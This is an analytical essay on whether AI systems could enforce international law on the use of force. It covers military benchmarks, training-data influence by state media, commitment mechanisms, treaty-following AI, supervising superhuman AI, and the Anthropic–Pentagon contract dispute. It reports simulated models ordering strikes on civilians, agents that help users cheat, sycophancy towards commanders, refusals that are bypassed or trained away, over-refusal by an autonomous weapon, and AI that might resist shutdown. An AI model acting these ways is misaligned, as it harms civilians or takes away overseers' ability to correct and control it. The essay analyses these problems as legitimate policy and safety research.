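Most military tests of language models cover how to fight lawfully, not whether a country may use force at all. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent.

That result measures agreement with American military documents, which supplied the correct answers. Another country's armed forces might accept different answers to some questions, particularly those on when a soldier may respond to "hostile intent". A model could get a perfect score by knowing American doctrine without being neutral between the United States and anyone else.

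A model can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acted as countries. All three chose civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. Newer models may behave better, but GPT-4o chose civilian targets despite its excellent exam result, which suggests that governments should test an enforcer's decisions as well as its answers to questions about the law.

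### Who writes the training data?

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which governments write or control. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

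To test whether this material changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, a small and now old model, further. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other news articles on similar topics had a weaker effect. The researchers also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Commercial models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

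The researchers think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that states will start using it deliberately. Governments can also regulate AI companies directly. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

Customary international law is especially vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because it depends on what governments do and say. When a foreign ministry declares that its navy may fire on suspected smugglers, the statement is both evidence of that state's legal view and an attempt to change the law. If friendly newspapers and institutes repeat it ten thousand times, a competent lawyer will still count one state, but a model that learns from how often a claim appears may treat the repetition as wide agreement.

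In early 2025, chatbots could already distinguish well-established customary rules from doubtful ones, and ChatGPT could produce a credible draft treaty on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. But the evidence they gave was often bad. Asked to document the views of several African, Asian and Latin American governments on state responsibility, ChatGPT cited one report about the rights of sexual minorities in Africa. Meta's chatbot described the Nicaragua case as a US Supreme Court ruling. Those models are now obsolete, and a newer system that looks up and checks its sources should make fewer such mistakes. Better citations would not remove the incentive to flood the record with planted documents, though, because those documents would be real.

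An enforcer could weigh legal views by how many governments hold them instead of how many pages support them. It would then have to decide how to count the many small states that never publish a view on self-defence. If it treated their silence as consent, its reading of the law would favour the states that state their views most, which are often the ones that use force.

### One border clash, three answers

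Suppose an AI enforcer has solved all these problems. It has every relevant fact and ignores the names of the countries. It then receives the following case.

Forty years ago Aldia captured a ridge that an old treaty had placed in Corvania. A ceasefire has held since, but talks about returning the ridge have failed. One night sixty Corvanian soldiers seize an outpost there and kill four Aldian guards. Corvania's generals have prepared a larger advance, which their government hasn't yet approved. The next morning Aldia bombs the artillery that would support the advance, killing thirty soldiers inside Corvania. Each country asks the enforcer to stop the other.

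| | Restrictive reading | Permissive reading | Title reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main principle | A long ceasefire protects whoever holds the land, and a small clash is not an armed attack | Any unlawful force triggers self-defence | An occupation is a continuing armed attack, however old |
| Corvania's seizure of the outpost | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful self-defence |
| Aldia's bombing | Unlawful | Lawful, if necessary and proportionate | Unlawful |
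| What the enforcer does | Sends the Corvanians back and stops the bombing | Sends the Corvanians back | Stops Aldia and lets Corvania advance |

Each reading has serious support. The restrictive reading combines the International Court of Justice's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force with Ruys and Rodríguez Silvestre's view of long ceasefires. The United States holds the main principle of the permissive reading, and Akande and Tzanakopoulos defend the main principle of the title reading.

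An AI could apply any of the three readings with perfect consistency. If researchers swapped Aldia and Corvania, it would give the same answer with the names reversed, and so pass the kind of test that Abboud and colleagues designed. But Corvania would lose the ridge under the first two readings and could recover it under the third.

The choice would also favour some kinds of country in every later dispute. The restrictive reading helps whoever holds land now, including past conquerors. The permissive reading helps countries with good intelligence and long-range weapons, because they can make the most use of a broad right to strike back. The title reading helps countries that have lost territory, but it risks restarting wars that ended decades ago.

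The enforcer would still favour one side if it tried to avoid choosing by freezing everyone in place. Freezing positions after the raid would let Corvania keep the outpost, while restoring those of the day before the raid would let Aldia keep the whole ridge. Following the majority of states would be more defensible, but many states have never stated a view on these questions. A bargain weighted by power might favour whichever country had the stronger allies.

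Governments could instead agree on a reading in advance and publish how it would apply to a long list of hypothetical cases. That would make the enforcer's decisions easier to predict and any favouritism easier to spot. But most governments already know which reading suits them. Corvania would be unlikely to sign a treaty adopting the restrictive reading unless it got something in return, such as binding arbitration over the ridge.

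## Whether the enforcer itself could be bound

Aldia and Corvania could agree in advance on how an enforcer should interpret the rules, but the agreement would achieve little if the enforcer could later ignore it. By definition, nobody can compel a dominant enforcer to obey. Other states might still bind it before it became dominant, by ensuring that a breach would harm its interests or by insisting on AI systems that refuse to take part in a breach.

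### Why a promise may not last

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. It would need a credible commitment, meaning a promise that its rivals have reason to think it will keep.

One obstacle is the "power-shift problem". A government that needs foreign bases, trade and votes has reasons to keep its word. With a decisive advantage it might need none of them, so its behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave then. If AI made its country many times richer, even a huge financial penalty could become trivial.

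The type-shift problem is that an enforcer's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders may grow more ambitious as great power comes within reach. President George H. W. Bush declined to march on Baghdad in 1991, but his son's administration invaded Iraq twelve years later.

In Patell and Guest's model, a promise holds only while a country would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Suppose that breaking a promise would gain the United States 20 units and lose it 30 in trade and trust. It would end up 10 worse off, so it keeps its word. If it then pulls ahead in AI and the gain rises to 100 while the loss stays at 30, breaking the promise would leave it 70 better off. In practice, the loss would probably shrink as the gain grew, because other countries would have less to withhold.

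### Raising the price of a breach

A government "ties its hands" when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. The usual method is a public promise, which gives voters and allies a reason to punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving an adversary if the country benefited. Foreign governments might want to punish the deception, but a dominant state could ignore them.

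Sunk costs are costs that a government pays now and can't recover, whatever it does later. The United States might, for example, pay for a vast medical programme in rival countries to show goodwill. But an aggressive government has more reason to pay for such a programme than a restrained one. Suppose either kind of government would lose 50 if its rivals launched a preventive war. The restrained government would spend up to 50 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 150, because avoiding the war also lets it gain 100 from aggression later. The aggressive government would pay any amount that the restrained one would, so rivals can't tell from the spending which kind they face. The same is true of costs that a government pays in instalments, whatever it does.

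Reducible costs, which the government pays in advance and recovers if it behaves well, are more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. The table compares the three methods once the gain from a breach has reached 100.

| Arrangement | Result of keeping the promise | Result of breaking it | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
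| Tied hands: a breach costs 30 | 0 | +70 | No |
| Sunk cost: 30 spent in advance | −30 | +70 | No |
| Escrow: 120 held, returned for good behaviour | 0 | −20 | Yes |

Escrow works here only because the deposit is larger than the gain. If the gain rose to 500, the United States would have to deposit more than 500, and few legislatures would hand over so much. A fixed return date is also a problem, because a country could attack the day after it got its assets back. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can still use while someone else holds it, such as AI chips in a foreign country. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. A country able to overpower its rivals might also be able to overpower the host, but it would have to do so before the host destroyed the chips.

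Tied hands and escrow work by restraining an aggressive government. They seldom help rivals identify one, because in the model an aggressive government normally makes the same promise as a restrained one. It would refuse only if it feared losing its lead so much that it would rather fight now than leave the lead unused.

Congress could make a first strike somewhat harder by passing a law that requires consultation beforehand, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and would last more than a week. An attack run by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The Justice Department relied on a similar gap when it decided that the raid on Caracas would not be a war in the constitutional sense.

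### Removing the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is an arrangement that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to overpower its rivals. One version is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after another state has attacked. Eric Drexler published the idea in 1986. Rivals would need to verify that the shields worked as claimed, that nobody could fool the sensors, and that the United States had few other weapons. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

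These devices suit a state that has promised to leave others alone, but an enforcer has to act in other countries. A missile that disabled itself at every foreign border could not have helped drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. A shield that could respond to an attack on any country would need criteria for determining who had attacked whom, and whoever wrote them would be interpreting the law of self-defence for everyone.

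Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that might cut power to the American military's main data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. They compare this to the "snapback" clause in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could start a countdown, after which UN sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned. A physical switch would not depend on other governments' co-operation, but a false alarm could cripple a country's defences during a crisis.

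Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative. They think it very unlikely that the United States would now give up so much control, and far from obvious that it should.

### What a rival's doubts do

Rivals may not need a perfect guarantee. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival compares the harm it would suffer by attacking now with the harm it expects if it waits. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 40 units of harm and losing its independence would do 200. It has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 20 per cent (40/200).

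That chance is the product of three probabilities: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, and that it would then use that advantage against the rival. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the condition to its left is met.

| Rival's situation | Possible | Attained | Used | Overall chance | Reason to strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the advantage is coming | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
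| Doubtful about AI | 50% | 60% | 40% | 12% | No |
| Convinced by later progress | 90% | 80% | 40% | 29% | Yes |
| Same, after some reassurance | 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% | No |

In the last row, the United States has reduced the perceived chance of aggression from 40 to 25 per cent, which is enough even though its promise is still not fully believable. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would need even less reassurance, because the promise would only have to last until then.

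This is the most hopeful part of Patell and Guest's argument, but it concerns avoiding a war before anyone has a decisive advantage. A rival's doubts would not bind the United States once it had that advantage. A rival that wrongly believed such a lead was impossible would not attack, and would later be at the winner's mercy. Progress in AI would also tend to remove the first two doubts, leaving the rival to rely on American intentions.

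The argument also offers little to weak states. The United States has a reason to reassure China because China could start a terrible war, but it has no such reason to reassure Venezuela. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another country's survival, so a promise of restraint would not have covered the seizure of Venezuela's president. Article 2(4) does cover the seizure, and it protects Venezuela as much as China.

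### Writing sovereignty into the model

A state that relied on AI systems to run its weapons, intelligence and cyber operations would be easier to bind if those systems refused to break the rules. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Patell and Guest suggest that developers could write such promises into model specifications and train their systems to follow them.

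In its modest form, the promise to keep the sovereignty clause is a signal. The government could publish the procedure for changing the specification, limit access to any version without the clause, and let auditors report the clause's removal. Breaking the promise would then take more steps and involve more people. The ambitious form, a foreclosure guarantee that every American AI system would always refuse to help overpower another country, faces much harder objections.

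Developers can't yet make a model's refusals fully reliable, and users often find ways around them. Even if refusals were reliable, rivals would have to verify them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can train the refusals away with little computation, so a model that passed inspection last month may no longer refuse today. Rivals would also have to rule out undisclosed systems.

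A refusal to plan an invasion might not be enough either. A system that only did scientific research could still discover a material or guidance method that made an invasion possible. Refusing all such work would mean giving up many civilian benefits. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms built into AI chips that could stop the chips from running systems with specified dangerous abilities. In 2025 their designers thought the technology might take several more years. These mechanisms would have the same difficulty with research that has both civilian and military uses.

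If AI systems help build their successors, each system would have to refuse to build one that lacks the sovereignty rule. But developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a rule that every generation protects from change would make this harder.

A method that could permanently bind an AI to respect sovereignty could also bind it to a bad principle. Even the right principle can produce bad results if nobody can revise it. An AI built in 1900 to protect sovereignty as the great powers then understood it would have defended their colonial empires. By contrast, states can replace a peremptory norm of international law by accepting a new one of the same rank.

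### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose a more specific design. A treaty-following agent would obey the government that uses it unless an order, or the agent's own plan for carrying it out, would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent might:

1. look for treaty provisions that its goal or plan could breach
2. work out what those provisions could plausibly mean
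3. consult other law, or the rulings of an arbitral body, if the text is unclear
4. estimate how likely the action is to be a breach
5. refuse if that likelihood is above the level of legal risk that the parties have accepted

The proposal responds to a real danger that an AI agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law could break a treaty without an explicit order, and officials could deny responsibility. Unlike some human officials, the agent might not refuse illegal orders, leak them, or fear prison. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people found ways to induce AI agents to cheat for them without saying exactly what to do. The agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did.

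Treaty-following agents could also ease a familiar problem in arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but governments fear exposing military secrets. If the agents refused to cheat, inspectors might need to monitor less of their work. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the government was using approved agents everywhere, because it could otherwise give the forbidden task to another department's unapproved AI.

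Maas and Olasunkanmi limit the method to treaties written for it, which could forbid agents from attacking designated power grids or helping to stage a coup. They leave existing treaties such as the Charter, and customary law, to later work, reasoning that if the method fails with purpose-made treaties, it will probably fail elsewhere too.

This limit is sensible, but it removes much of what a minimal order needs. An agent can check whether a power grid is on a list, but it can't look up how imminent an attack must be under Article 51, because states have never agreed. A treaty could set a threshold, but it would protect only against the acts its parties had managed to define. A small country left out of the talks might get no protection.

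Reading the law correctly is also difficult. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, including some near-perfect ones, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Better models may close that gap, but it would still be hard to tell whether an agent's written reasoning showed how it had reached its decision. Models may also tell users what they want to hear, which is a serious fault when the users are generals seeking advice.

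In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object that asking a language model to police itself by reasoning about a treaty is "merely advanced prompt engineering". They would instead rely on fixed limits on what an agent can access. An agent without access to missile controls can't launch a missile, however badly it reasons.

Access controls are more dependable for simple prohibitions, but somebody still has to judge whether a permitted missile launch is self-defence or aggression. They are also weak at binding a government, because the government normally decides who has access. Binding the United States would require a foreign state or an international body to hold some of the keys.

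Law-following AI, the broader idea from which treaty-following AI developed, would follow applicable law in general. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that the case for it is strongest in government. Immunity from lawsuits and the chance of a pardon already weaken the threat of punishment there, and AI agents would not fear punishment by default. AI agents that refused to act illegally would help make up for this weak deterrence.

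Too many refusals can also be dangerous. The workshop's example is an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and leaves friendly soldiers exposed. Designers would also have to choose how the agent interprets law, for example by its text or by its purpose.

An agent enforcing the ban on force would also need a rule for whose law prevails. An agent that accepted the Justice Department's lawyers as the final authority could have helped with the Caracas raid and still counted as law-following.

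### Keeping authority limited

If the AI itself were the enforcer, people would have to supervise a system more capable than they are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superhuman AI could hold limited public authority, assuming that it at least tries to do its job. Five conditions define the arrangement:

- The AI is far more capable than any human institution and has a defined role in government.
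- Its authority covers only a specified field, such as checking compliance with a treaty.
- National and local institutions keep all other powers.
- Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- Its authority needs regular renewal.

The night watchman's duties could change only with the agreement of the major powers, so any one of them could keep a failing AI in place by withholding agreement. The Libya mandate had the same flaw. If the AI's authority instead expired every ten years unless the major powers agreed to renew it, any one of them could end it. This would let states remove a bad enforcer, but they might also lose a good one over an unrelated quarrel.

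Rost applies six tests to this limited arrangement and finds that it fails four, however it is designed, because of the gap in ability between the AI and people. People could not assess the AI's reasons, so it would lack legitimacy. It could interfere with them at will, even if it never did, which some philosophers regard as domination. Its success would encourage governments to give it more work. And a single AI would be a single point of failure. Several AIs checking one another, or independent reviewers enforcing the limits of the mandate, might help with the last two problems. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to the first two.

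The remaining tests are whether people can hold the AI to account and whether they can correct it. Both depend on unsolved technical problems. If a system could resist being switched off, people can switch it off only if it is willing to let them, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that willingness in a superhuman AI.

Rost's most useful point is that the usual checks could all fail at once. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Each check can make up for weakness in another because legislators can judge for themselves whether inflation is under control. If nobody could judge an AI's performance, explanations, questioning and sanctions would all be ineffective.

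That argument is weaker for a narrow peacekeeping role than for government in general. People don't need to follow an AI's reasoning to see that an invading army has gone home. Rost similarly suggests restricting such an AI to fields in which people can judge the results. It would be much harder to judge an AI that destroyed missiles because it predicted an attack, since nobody could check whether the attack would have happened. An enforcer that only reversed invasions would therefore be easier to supervise than one that also tried to prevent them, though more people might die before it acted. Even if people could see that an enforcer was breaking the rules, they might be unable to stop it.

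### Claude and the Pentagon

American forces reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic and the Pentagon then argued publicly over who could set limits on the military's use of Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

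Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

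The department had relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

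On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling stands unless the court agrees. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

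Both sides have serious arguments. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not a company's directors, and commanders need to know that their equipment will work. On the other hand, a promise to use a model only lawfully is weak if the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful. A company may also have good reasons not to sell its product for every legal purpose.

Neither side's terms would have prevented the raid. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but special forces carried out the raid, and it was not mass surveillance. The Justice Department had approved it without deciding whether it broke international law, so the government could call it a lawful use. A limit based on Article 2(4)'s ban on force would have applied, but neither side's terms included one.

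The dispute also suggests that a developer controls a model's limits only while its customer accepts them. The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to lift its prohibitions, but it could stop using the company as a supplier. A government with several suppliers can choose one that imposes fewer limits, and a government that holds a model's weights can train the limits away. The courts were deciding only whether the department could exclude a supplier, not what a military AI should refuse to do.

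Foreign governments had no say in this, even though their countries were the most likely targets. A sovereignty clause in an American model specification would therefore do little to reassure the Chinese or Venezuelan government if the US government could have it removed. A statute or treaty would make the clause harder to remove than a contract would, but whoever controlled the data centre could still load a different model.
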